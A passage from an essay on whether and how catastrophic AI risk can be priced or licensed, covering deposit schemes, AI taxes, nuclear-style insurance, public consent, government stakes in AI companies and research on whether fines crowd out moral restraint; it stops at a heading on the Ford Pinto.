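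The developer that goes first can expect to lose $200 billion overall, while one that waits while its rival goes first can expect to lose $1 trillion. Going first is better by $800 billion, so both hurry, although both would be better off if neither deployed. A worse disaster wouldn't remove this incentive, because the developer that waits suffers it too. With a loss of $100 trillion each, going first is still better by exactly $800 billion. Tan calls the conditions in which developers race towards an expected loss the "suicide region".

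The argument depends on the rival deploying anyway. Tan discusses a RAND study that found that two players who haven't started racing may both hold back if the harm from the likely disaster outweighs the advantage of going first.

Tan proposes making the developer deposit money with an independent custodian before deployment, either in escrow or through a catastrophe bond. The developer gets the money back if the deployment is safe. If it deploys without an independent safety certificate, it loses the deposit whether or not anything goes wrong, so the penalty doesn't depend on anyone surviving a catastrophe to collect it.

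Tan calculates that the deposit should be twice what the disaster would cost one player, or $20 trillion in the example, so that the developer takes account of both players' losses. Tan concedes that such a deposit is impossible in practice for a global disaster, but argues that a smaller one would still help, especially against disasters people could survive.

The deposit may not need to be that large. In Tan's equations, the developer loses it only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, a one-in-ten chance here, but under the rule Tan describes in the text, the developer loses it for any uncertified deployment. A certain loss of $2 trillion deters the developer as much as a one-in-ten chance of losing $20 trillion. But even $2 trillion is more than Anthropic is worth. Tan also admits that a developer might treat the loss as a reasonable price for total dominance, as the hiker does his fine.

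The other remedy is to share the prize, so that coming second is not as bad. In the example, the winner would have to give its rival about 48 per cent of it. Tan suggests a windfall clause for this, but the clause O'Keefe and colleagues designed pays the public, not the company that came second. Anthropic's 5 per cent fund would also do almost nothing to slow such a race, since the winner would keep 95 per cent and the loser would still get nothing.

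### Taxes on AI

Taxes would be the easiest of these charges to collect. Companies already know how to file tax returns, and Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority when other bills would need more votes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) argues that taxes can discourage harmful activity, share out costs and gains, and pay for regulators. Senator Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Virginia's legislators have approved a tax on data centres' electricity use. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research.

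Faivre and Cen list catastrophic risk among the harms that AI companies impose on others. Tax collectors can't observe that risk, though they can count chips or kilowatt-hours. If two developers each buy $10 billion of chips, a 10 per cent tax costs each $1 billion, even if one is much more careless. The tax may slow both down by making computing more expensive, but it gives neither a reason to be more careful. Some companies might also move their data centres abroad.

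A chip tax is therefore better at raising money than at pricing danger, but the amount it can raise is limited. The $310 billion a year that Jones would spend on safety is more than four times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, so ordinary taxpayers would probably have to provide much of it for now.

### How nuclear operators pay

The United States has charged the nuclear power industry for the risk of a catastrophe since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to encourage private investment in the industry. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, plant owners pay an annual premium for $500 million of private insurance at each site.

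If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country helps to pay. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts an operator's share at up to $158 million for each reactor it has in the scheme, which covers 95 reactors. Operators pay this only after an accident, and a rule in the Federal Register (2023) limits the standard charge to $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. These payments, the private insurance and a possible 5 per cent surcharge total about $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that.

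Under the Act, Congress will then review the accident and decide what more to do. Victims would bear the rest of the loss unless taxpayers covered it. That loss could be large. In 2016, Japan's government estimated that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion, more than eleven times the American cap.

AI companies could afford a similar scheme, since the whole $16.3 billion is slightly less than Anthropic's revenue in one quarter. Sharing the cost would also give each developer a reason to worry about its most careless rival.

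Weil thinks a cap like this would be a mistake for AI. He argues that it makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but that it doesn't make companies treat a catastrophe as a threat to their profits. Nuclear regulators also know how to make a power plant safe, while nobody yet knows how to make the most powerful AI systems safe. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, notes that governments sometimes act as the insurer of last resort for nuclear accidents, and asks what would justify using public money to support private AI companies in the same way.

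A rough calculation supports Weil. If a reactor had a one-in-a-million chance each year of a $190 billion accident, the expected loss above the cap would be about $174,000 a year, which is small for a power plant. The public can tolerate this gap because safety rules keep accidents rare. With a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that killed everyone, the gap would be almost the whole $82 trillion. The insurance also does not give an operator permission to run its reactor. The operator needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut down a plant even if it has paid every premium.

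### If nobody can set the price

The possible prices for AI risk are too far apart to be useful. If the risk is 0.38 per cent, as the superforecasters estimated, and a life is valued at $1 million, a developer would owe each person $3,800. With Musk's estimate of 20 per cent and a value of $10 million a life, it would owe each person $2 million, more than 500 times as much. Officials who chose the wrong end of that range would either block a worthwhile project or allow one that nobody should accept.

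Officials can't measure the harm here, which counts against a price under Cooter's rule. They also don't fully know the right conduct, which counts against a sanction. Weil doubts that regulators could write any rules that would make AI safe, short of banning systems above a certain level of capability.

Setting a limit on risk still takes much less information than setting a price. A 10 per cent chance that an AI system kills everyone is 100,000 times the one-in-a-million limit for rocket launches. Even if officials had set the limit 1,000 times too low and overestimated the risk tenfold, the true risk would still be over the right limit. For risks of that size, failing to find a price is a reason to prohibit the system until its developer can show that the risk is far lower.

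The best objection is that delay may also lead to deaths. Tan treats the losses from delay as finite and recoverable, but the deaths of people waiting for a cure are permanent. About 62 million people die each year. If AI would halve that number, each year of delay would mean 31 million more deaths, about the same as the expected deaths from a 0.38 per cent chance of killing everyone alive. A regulator who trusted the superforecasters and expected such a large medical benefit could justify only a short delay. At a 10 per cent risk, though, the expected deaths would equal the number AI would prevent in more than 26 years, and no one has shown that AI will halve the death rate.

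Prohibition is therefore right for risks of several per cent, but it becomes harder to defend as the risk falls. Once a system is within the limit, a rough charge is better than none. A shared insurance pool could pay for accidents that people survive, and a tax could fund safety research even if nobody knew exactly how high to set the tax. Developers should have to pay these charges and also meet the limit, just as a nuclear operator needs both insurance and a licence.

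## Who could sell a permission to endanger everyone

Even if officials agreed on a price for the risk, a developer would still have to find someone with the right to sell permission. A man who pays a park ranger $100 for the right to litter does not get that right, because the ranger does not have it to sell. The seller of an AI permission could be the people who would bear the risk, a national government or an international body, but perhaps none of them can sell it.

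### Asking all 8.2 billion people

A villager may agree to let a quarry endanger him, so perhaps everyone alive could agree to let an AI developer endanger them. Under a property rule, the developer would need each person's consent. It couldn't build the system without also endangering those who refused, so a single refusal would block the sale for everyone.

Unanimity is unlikely even in a small group. If each of 1,000 villagers independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing every offer, the chance that nobody refuses is about one in 23,000. If each person's chance of refusing is only one in a billion, the chance that everyone in the world agrees is about one in 3,600.

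Other people would refuse in order to get more. Suppose the system would earn its developer $1 trillion. The last person to sign could demand nearly all of it, since the developer gets nothing without that signature, so everyone would want to sign last. Even modest demands could stop the project, because $125 for each person on Earth would total more than $1 trillion. The developer couldn't pay only the people who sincerely objected, because people holding out for money would refuse too.

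People also differ about how much risk is worth taking. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction for the benefits of AI, a number he calls his "Faust parameter". But he can consent only for himself. Other people may accept no risk at all, and a unanimous sale would have to satisfy the most cautious person on Earth. Agreeing to one such risk is also different from agreeing to a series of them. If each new model carried a 2 per cent chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

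### Taking the money, or saying nothing

A developer might accept something less than explicit consent. Suppose it puts $9 into everybody's bank account, with a note saying that anyone who keeps the money accepts the risk from its next model. Most people would keep it, including those who hated the idea, because sending it back would leave them $9 poorer and in the same danger. Taking money shows consent only if refusing it would have made a difference, as it does when a villager can stop the quarry's blasting by turning down its cheque.

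Under American law, cashing a cheque marked "payment in full" sometimes settles a disputed debt. But the person who cashes it gives up only their own claim, and a neighbour who is owed money by the same company can still sue.

Silence is sometimes consent. The philosopher A. John Simmons gives the example of a chairman who tells his board that he wants to move the next meeting and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, the board has agreed. The members know he is asking and how long they have to answer, and they can object easily and with little harm to themselves. No AI company has put a question like this to the public, with a deadline and a promise to stop if people object.

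Staying put isn't consent either if people have nowhere else to go. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that even travelling on a country's roads amounts to tacit consent to its government. David Hume replied in 1748 that this is like saying a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, though he would drown if he left. Chatbot users have a little more choice than Hume's passenger, but they would still be in danger if they stopped using chatbots.

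### The taxi driver who at least asks

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver suggests jumping the gap. This would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver with OpenAI's Sam Altman, who was then about to decide whether to release GPT-5. The driver at least asked the passengers, whereas Altman had asked very few, perhaps none, of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

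Häggström concedes that the cases also differ because nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new model causes a catastrophe, and because GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes. But far more people could also die, so he concludes that Altman had an even stronger duty than the driver to hold back. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no catastrophe followed, but this doesn't refute his argument, because a driver who lands the jump was still wrong to try it.

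The comparison is less fair about asking for consent, because the driver can ask three passengers in a few seconds and let a nervous one out before he jumps. Häggström recognises the difficulty of asking everyone and explains it with an argument from Sven Ove Hansson. If every person may veto a large engineering project, nearly all such projects will stop. But if people can't opt out, it is wrong to call the arrangement informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent from the whole population instead of individual consent. This would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it.

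### Whether a government may sell what it may license

Governments already license nuclear plants, rocket launches and new drugs, so an elected government could plausibly license an AI system too. That doesn't mean it could sell the licence. A judge with the power to acquit a defendant may not sell him the acquittal, even if all the money goes to the treasury. She has that power so that innocent people go free, and a defendant's wealth is not evidence that he is innocent.

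Licences often carry fees, and that isn't corrupt. According to ACUS (2023), a federal agency that advises on administrative procedure, some American laws fix the amount of a fee, while others give a formula or an aim, such as recovering the full cost of a service. A company that pays the fee may still be refused, as with drug reviews. When a permission is sold, the official grants it because of the money and would otherwise have refused.

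In August 2025 the United States struck something close to a bargain with the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, which agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain sales to China to secure export licences (Lowenkron and Sasso, *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*, 2025). The government had restricted these exports for national security reasons. Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) quotes President Trump as saying that he wanted Nvidia to pay the country something "because I'm giving you a release". He first asked for 20 per cent. That December he announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the more powerful H200 chip, with 25 per cent going to the United States (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, 2026).

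Trump defended the August deal by calling the chip obsolete and saying that China already had something like it. A month earlier, his administration had said it would approve the exports. If the chip was harmless, Nvidia should have received its licences without paying. Paying 15 per cent of the revenue wouldn't have made a dangerous chip safer, and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi argued that the government should have prohibited the sales in that case. The administration couldn't easily call the payment a tax, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The export control law also bars the government from charging for considering a licence application.

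Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, told Export Compliance Daily that such payments give agencies a reason to issue licences that harm national security "because they want the cash". An AI regulator with the same arrangement would face a similar temptation, especially from the richest developers.

Governments sell some permissions outright, such as leases to drill for oil and rights to use radio frequencies. The public owns something scarce, and the government has to choose who gets it. A company that wins a drilling lease must still follow the safety rules.

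The distinction is harder to draw for a legislature deciding whether to allow a technology at all. It can fairly count tax revenue or a public dividend among the benefits, so it may sometimes accept a risk it would have refused without the money. But it can set the terms in advance for every company and debate them in public, and voters can remove the members who chose them. Nvidia's rate, by contrast, came out of a private conversation between its chief executive and the president.

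### OpenAI's offer and the referee with shares

OpenAI's reported offer of a 5 per cent stake is hard to classify. The *Financial Times* article in The Irish Times described it as an attempt to "clear political obstacles" by securing the administration's "financial buy-in". But two people familiar with the talks said Altman had argued that a public stake was the best way to share the benefits of AI. OpenAI declined to comment.

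The timing made the offer look like a trade. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) reports that the White House had just asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners. The administration was deciding who could use OpenAI's product while it discussed owning part of the company. But *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Altman first pitched the idea in early 2025, long before the White House asked for limits on GPT-5.6.

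The news site SAN points out that OpenAI volunteered the stake, unlike other companies in which the government had recently taken shares. The government paid $8.9 billion for its share of Intel, but the reports mention neither a payment to OpenAI nor a promise of approval, so the offer doesn't meet the test for an exchange. It resembles a gift from a company to the office deciding its case. Many governments forbid officials to accept such gifts, even without proof that the giver got anything in return. OpenAI's shares would go to the public rather than to an official, which removes the worst of the problem, but the offer could still influence officials who want the public to have the money.

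Nothing had come of the offer by October. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the president ruled out nationalising AI companies. When asked about taking shares, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. Trump also repeated that he opposes AI regulation, so it is hard to know what a stake would change.

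If the government did take shares, it would profit from the success of a company it regulates. It is already in this position with other companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Tad DeHaven of Cato says the government is now a referee with "a personal stake in the teams", so it could favour the companies it partly owns over their competitors. He also says the administration acquired the stakes without congressional approval. Some Democrats worry that nothing prevents the stakes from influencing permits and other regulatory decisions.

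A small government stake in OpenAI is arguably not a completely new conflict of interest, because the government already profits from every successful company. Of each $100 that OpenAI might earn in profit, the treasury would take $21 in federal tax, and a 5 per cent stake would entitle it to only about $4 more. But OpenAI's rivals pay the same tax rate, so the tax gives officials no reason to prefer OpenAI, while a stake in OpenAI alone would. Altman's plan for every leading developer to contribute 5 per cent would remove most of that favouritism, although officials would still have a reason to protect the contributors from newcomers. Politicians also notice share prices, which change in public every day. Trump told TIME that the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion.

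Ownership could also make a regulator stronger. In 2025 the government obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto decisions such as closing plants. A golden share in an AI developer could let officials stop a dangerous training run without giving them any profit from allowing it. An ordinary 5 per cent stake would give the government a share of the profits but very few votes. Senator Sanders's bill, which SAN says would give the government 50 per cent of the voting shares, would provide much more control but also create a far larger conflict of interest.

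### People in other countries

Congress could at most accept a risk on behalf of Americans, but about 96 per cent of the people exposed to a global catastrophe live outside the United States and can't vote out a government that gets the decision wrong.

International law has dealt with a smaller version of this problem. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a Canadian smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 1941 that no country may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country. Canada's power to license the smelter therefore did not include the power to permit serious damage to American farms.

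An international body would represent more of the people at risk. Altman has proposed "a US-led international forum" to set standards and analyse risks, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company*. The forum would share the technology with participating countries and companies that follow its rules. It could help coordinate safety work, but it would be a poor source of permission. Countries would get access to AI in return for joining, and those that stayed out would face the same danger without the benefits. A poor country might join because it couldn't risk being left behind, which comes close to a desperate exchange.

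Getting every country to agree to a treaty would be easier than getting every person to agree. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing, all of them would agree about one time in seven. But governments don't always represent the people in danger, and international bodies can fail to protect them too. In 1954 Marshall Islanders asked the United Nations to stop American nuclear tests on their islands, which the United States governed on the UN's behalf. The responsible UN council urged precautions, and the tests went on until 1958. The United States set up a $150 million compensation fund in the 1980s, but the islanders had never agreed to the tests.

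It seems most likely that nobody can sell permission to endanger everyone. Individuals can sell only their own consent, and governments have authority over risk because they are supposed to judge it for the people they represent. Governments could still grant permission without selling it, just as courts can acquit people but can't sell acquittals. A group of governments could permit a system they judged safe enough, and the more of the world they represented, the better their claim to decide would be.

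### What would count as public permission

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, gives one answer. It calls for a ban on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially every mental task. The ban would end only once scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and the AI controllable, and once the public had given its "strong public buy-in". More than 70,000 people have signed the statement.

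Here "buy-in" means agreement, whereas the *Financial Times* used it to mean shares. The signatories also require scientific consensus, so a company couldn't satisfy them just by making a dangerous system popular. But the statement doesn't specify how strong public support must be, who would measure it, or which countries' publics count. A referendum, a legislative vote and a series of favorable polls would give very different kinds of permission.

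Pollsters have asked Americans related questions. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the consultancy Bryson Gillette, reports a survey of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute published. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, covers 1,007 likely voters. The table also includes an AP-NORC poll of American adults.

| Poll | Question | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
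| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | How superhuman AI should be developed | 64% never, or only after confirming that it is safe and controllable; 16% through normal business or as fast as possible |
| Bryson Gillette, same survey | "Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI" | International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations lead; technology companies come fourth |
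| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Whether companies should have to prove that they can control smarter-than-human AI before building it | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute, same survey | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems until research proves them safe | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| AI Policy Institute, same survey | The same ban, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
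| AP-NORC, cited by The National in October 2026 | Whether AI is developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

On these figures, American developers don't have strong public support for building superhuman AI under current conditions. But only 30 per cent of adults in the 2025 survey said superhuman AI should never be developed, and most voters in the 2026 survey preferred standards to a ban.

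People's answers also depend heavily on the alternative. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them without AI rules, 57 per cent chose the ban. Only 38 per cent did when the alternative included safety rules. People's limited knowledge is also a weak basis for informed consent, whichever way they answer. Just under half of the adults in the 2025 survey could correctly judge whether AI can already deceive people.

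None of the questions in the table offers anyone money. To learn whether people would sell their permission, a pollster would have to name a risk and a price, for example by asking, "Would you accept a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone in return for $10,000?" Respondents might not take such an odd question seriously. Even if nine in ten said yes, the tenth would face the same danger without having agreed to it.

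### The railways didn't have everyone's consent either

Defenders of AI companies can reply that no large technology has ever had everyone's consent. Railways, electricity and cars all killed people who never agreed to them. They are right, and as Häggström accepts, this defeats any demand for unanimous consent.

AI developers may still need permission. Britain's early railway companies had to get an Act of Parliament before they could take land for a line. In 1825 Parliament rejected the first bill for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway after questioning exposed errors in George Stephenson's survey of the route. The company commissioned a new survey and got its Act the following year. It paid landowners for their land, but it needed the Act as well.

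People also had time to learn from railway accidents. If a crash killed dozens of passengers, Parliament could then demand better brakes and signals. People can learn from a chatbot's mistakes in the same way, but they could not learn from a system that killed everyone.

The nearest precedent for a risk like that is the first nuclear test, and those in charge consulted nobody outside the project. According to Häggström, the physicists who studied whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere thought it very unlikely, but considered further work "highly desirable". The test's defenders can argue that a public vote would have revealed the bomb during a war. AI developers can't make that argument, because they announce their plans in public.

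The November 2026 midterms have been the only US national election since Häggström called for campaigns centred on AI risk, and CBS News reports that people saw them as a referendum on government corruption. A developer can't get consent from all eight billion people, but it could ask a legislature to decide and wait for the answer, as the railway company did.

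## Whether putting a price on conduct weakens restraint

A payment that buys no permission can still change how people behave. Sandel's corruption objection includes the factual claim that people who pay for something come to feel entitled to it and stop holding back. Economists call this crowding out, because the payment weakens a moral or social motive that was restraining people. If the claim is true of companies, an AI developer that gives money to the public might take less care to keep the public safe. The evidence starts with a much smaller problem, parents collecting their children late.

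### Ten day-care centres in Haifa

The economists Gneezy and Rustichini describe the best-known test in *A Fine is a Price* (2000). In 1998 they studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. The parents' contract did not mention lateness.

For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. Twelve weeks later the six centres dropped the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks. The table averages the figures for the individual centres.

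| Late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and did not fall after the fine ended. Dwight Lee's objection that the fine was too low might explain why it failed to reduce lateness, but it doesn't explain the increase, because even a low price should discourage people slightly more than no price.

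Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. The first is that the fine gave parents information. Before it, they didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and a strict owner might even have expelled their child. From the fine, they inferred that the owner was mild and that 10 shekels was the worst they had to fear. When she withdrew it, they still believed she was mild, so they had no reason to become punctual again.

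The second explanation is that the fine changed the social norm. Parents had seen the teacher's staying late as a favour they shouldn't abuse. Once the favour had a price, they could buy as much of it as they liked without guilt. This account needs an extra assumption to explain the last four weeks, when the extra care was free again. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that people follow the rule "once a commodity, always a commodity", and they admit that using three norms to explain three facts is not ideal.

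"A Fine Is a Price" does not rule out either explanation. The corruption objection needs the second, that the parents came to feel entitled to be late. If the first is right, they had always been willing to impose on the teacher and had just found out that they could get away with it.

### Whether the finding held

Ariel Rubinstein, an Israeli game theorist, doubted that the study had taken place as described. In remarks that Econlib quoted in October 2005, he complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he "was not allowed to talk with the teachers".

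Gneezy and Rustichini had by then run the study again, partly to answer Rubinstein. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) covers another ten centres over 18 weeks, six of which introduced the same 10-shekel fine. This time the managers agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness again rose in the centres with the fine, and rose further after the fine ended, while it stayed level in the other centres. The researchers also recorded each family separately and found that the families who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness the most.

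This replication succeeded, but the same two people ran it, in the same kind of centre and with the same small fine. Other researchers have got different results.

Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a fine still a price?*, surveyed people recruited through Amazon's MTurk, a website for small paid tasks. One survey described the day-care situation and another asked about reporting income for tax. Respondents saw one of two fines or an appeal to social norms, and said how they would behave. In both surveys the fines reduced misconduct, with very little sign that they displaced social motives, and respondents returned to their original answers once the fines were removed. Metcalf and colleagues note that the original day-care study had more than 2,000 citations.

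The surveys are weaker evidence than they look, because they collect people's predictions about their own behavior. The Haifa result is famous because hardly anyone would have predicted it, and few parents would say in a survey that a fine would make them pick up their children later.

In January 2013 Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, began charging parents who were late to collect children from its 32 after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, found that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents first and justified the charge by the trouble lateness caused staff. The charge rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude the child as a last resort. Every centre introduced the charge at once, so there was no comparison group, and some of the fall may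 have had other causes.

The result fits both of Gneezy and Rustichini's explanations. French parents knew they could face something worse than a fine, and the town had told them that lateness was still wrong.

Larger fines also seem to work in Israel. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine went up. At the time of the day-care study, the fine for running a red light was 1,000 shekels, a hundred times the fine for late parents.

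A small flat charge can increase the conduct it is meant to discourage, but this is not true of fines in general. Whether people feel entitled once they have paid is a separate question, and laboratory experiments are better at isolating it.

Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid people in advance to do a task. Anyone who didn't do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. One group had to pay the partner a small sum for failing, another had to pay in proportion to the extra work, and a third paid nothing. On average all three groups performed equally well, but having to pay made selfish people more reliable and considerate people less so. When the payment went to the experimenter instead of the partner, the considerate people became more reliable too.

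This result is the best evidence for the claim about entitlement, because who received the money mattered more than how much a person paid. Considerate people seem to have treated money paid to the partner as settling the matter, and money paid to a third party as a punishment. If that is true more widely, compensation is more likely than a fine to weaken restraint, even though it is fairer to the victim.

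When people pay may also matter. *Fines vs. Fees* (Teixeira, 2024) describes an online game in which players could take money from another participant for a fixed charge. Some paid it beforehand as a fee and others afterwards as a fine. The fee reduced the total taken, while the fine had no significant effect. With either charge, fewer players took anything, but those who did took more, perhaps because taking more did not raise the charge. Players also thought it more acceptable to take a large amount when there was a charge than when there was none.

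### The Swiss villagers who turned down the money

Offering people money can also make them less willing to bear a risk. In 1993 the economists Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 residents of central Switzerland whether they would accept a store for nuclear waste in their community. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997) reports that 51 per cent said yes, although many thought it dangerous. When the same people were asked whether they would accept it if the Swiss parliament also paid every resident between about $2,200 and $6,500 a year, support fell to 25 per cent.

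The payments were generous, at about six weeks' average salary according to an account in Marginal Revolution's *When are people OK with nuclear waste?* (2013). The interviewers raised the offer for everyone who turned it down, and only one person changed their mind.

The two explanations for the Haifa result have counterparts here. Residents might have taken a large payment as a sign that the waste was more dangerous than they had thought. But when interviewers asked about this directly, only about 6 per cent saw a link between the size of the payment and the level of risk. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that the money had displaced a sense of civic duty. Many residents were willing to take the waste for the country's sake, since it had to go somewhere, but not for pay.

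The order of the questions may have exaggerated the effect. Someone who has just agreed out of duty may refuse money to show that they meant it, and might have answered differently if the first question had included the payment. People may also vote differently from how they answer in an interview. Residents of Wolfenschiessen, the village chosen for the store, later voted for the project with a compensation package, though voters in the surrounding canton of Nidwalden rejected it in 1995 and 2002.

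*The old lady visits your backyard* (Frey, Oberholzer-Gee and Eichenberger, 1996) describes a "compensation cycle" in which payment at first reduces support but can eventually win a community over. In a randomised experiment published in 2022, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found that the prospect of a nearby waste store made people less willing to accept nuclear power, but that financial incentives could help to overcome this opposition.

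Switzerland has since chosen another site, Nördlich Lägern, near the German border. gfs.bern's 2023 survey, *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, found most people in favour, even though 53 per cent of residents near the site expected property values to fall and 73 per cent expected tensions among neighbours. People may therefore accept a burden they expect to harm them in some way if they believe somebody has to bear it.

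Half of the Swiss villagers were willing to take the waste before anyone mentioned money, so there was goodwill to lose. By contrast, most American adults already think AI is developing too fast, and few people think they have a civic duty to let a company endanger them. A payment might therefore do less damage to public support for AI than it did to support for the waste site, because there is less support to lose.

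### Taboo trade-offs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has a broader explanation for why offers of money can offend people. Most people willingly weigh one sum of money against another. They will also, reluctantly, weigh one life against another, which Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off. But people resent being asked to consider a taboo trade-off, which sets something they hold sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money.

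In 2000, Tetlock and colleagues tested how people judge someone who weighs a life against money. They used a story about a hospital administrator. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a sick boy or on other things the hospital needed. In another, he had to choose which of two sick boys to save. Readers admired him for thinking hard about the two boys, but they condemned him for thinking hard about the boy and the money, even when he then saved the boy.

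Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues found a similar reaction in a 2007 study of Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees. They described hypothetical peace deals that required people to give up something such as land or the right of return. Among those who considered it sacred, adding money to the deal increased anger and support for violence, while adding a painful symbolic concession by the other side, such as recognising its opponents' rights, reduced both.

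Communities often describe developers' payments as bribes, and Tetlock's theory suggests when they will do so. Noel Cass, Gordon Walker and Patrick Devine-Wright found the complaint common enough around British renewable energy projects in 2010 to put "bribes" in the title of their article. Money offered while a council is deciding on planning permission looks like payment for approval. The British government took a different approach in March 2025, when it promised households within 500 metres of new pylons up to £2,500 off their electricity bills over ten years, whether or not they supported the pylons.

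In the AI Policy Institute's poll, voters were much less likely to choose a ban on local data centres when the alternative included safety rules. This hints that protection may win over more people than money would, but the poll didn't test an offer of money, so it can't show which would work better. People offered safety rules don't have to weigh their safety against cash, so the offer should cause less offence.

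### Whether companies budget for fines

Crowding out could be weaker or stronger for a company than for a parent. The parent who comes late both pays the fine and feels the guilt. In a company, a manager may decide to skip a safety test, the shareholders pay if the company is fined, and perhaps nobody feels guilty, so there may be less moral restraint for a payment to weaken. But a company can also easily include a known penalty in its cost calculations, which could make crowding out stronger.

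Among existing experiments, those on contracts come closest to company behaviour. Businesses often write a sum into a contract that either side must pay if it fails to perform. *Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach?* reports experiments in which people were more willing to break a contract for profit if it contained such a clause. A caterer tempted to abandon a wedding for a better offer would presumably hesitate less if his contract said "cancellation by the caterer: $1,000". *The Moral-Hazard Effect of Liquidated Damages* (Hoeppner, Freund and Depoorter, 2017) also found that people performed less well under these clauses, but this seems to have been partly because they resented the clause and retaliated by making less effort.

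Studies of companies have found mixed results for fines. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found in 2005 that when a regulator fined an American pulp or paper mill for water pollution, violations by mills across the state fell by about two-thirds in the following year. Warnings and other non-monetary penalties had no detectable effect. Almost all of the fines' effect came from the regulator's reputation, as other mills realised that it was strict. This is the reverse of the information explanation for Haifa, in which parents learned from the small fine that the day-care owner was mild.

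A penalty that is small relative to a company's income, like the $1 million maximum in California's AI law, could strengthen or weaken restraint, depending on how the state enforces it. If the attorney general brought a case quickly and other measures followed, developers would probably take the law more seriously. If the state only collected the money, they would learn, as the day-care parents did, that a small fine is the only consequence of breaking the rule.

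In 2014, Sally Simpson and colleagues reviewed the research on corporate crime and found little evidence that punishment by itself deters companies. Combining measures, such as inspections, penalties and advice, had clearer effects. In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, said that between 10 and 20 per cent of the Justice Department's major corporate criminal settlements involved a company that had settled with the department before. That is a lot for a penalty meant to deter, but it doesn't show how many companies would have reoffended without the earlier settlement. The repeat settlements may also partly reflect company size, since the largest companies attract the most attention from prosecutors and have the most employees who might break the law.

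Facebook is often cited as a company that treats fines as a cost. In 2012 it settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. The commission later found that Facebook had broken that settlement, and in 2019 it imposed a $5 billion penalty, equal to about a month of the company's revenue. Facebook had already set aside $3 billion, and its share price rose when newspapers reported the size of the penalty.

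This doesn't show that Facebook had planned to break the rules and pay. Accounting standards require a company to set money aside once it expects a loss, and investors may have been relieved that the penalty wasn't larger. To show that a company had made such a plan, one would need a document from before the offence in which somebody compared the fine with the profit and recommended going ahead.

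### The Ford Pinto

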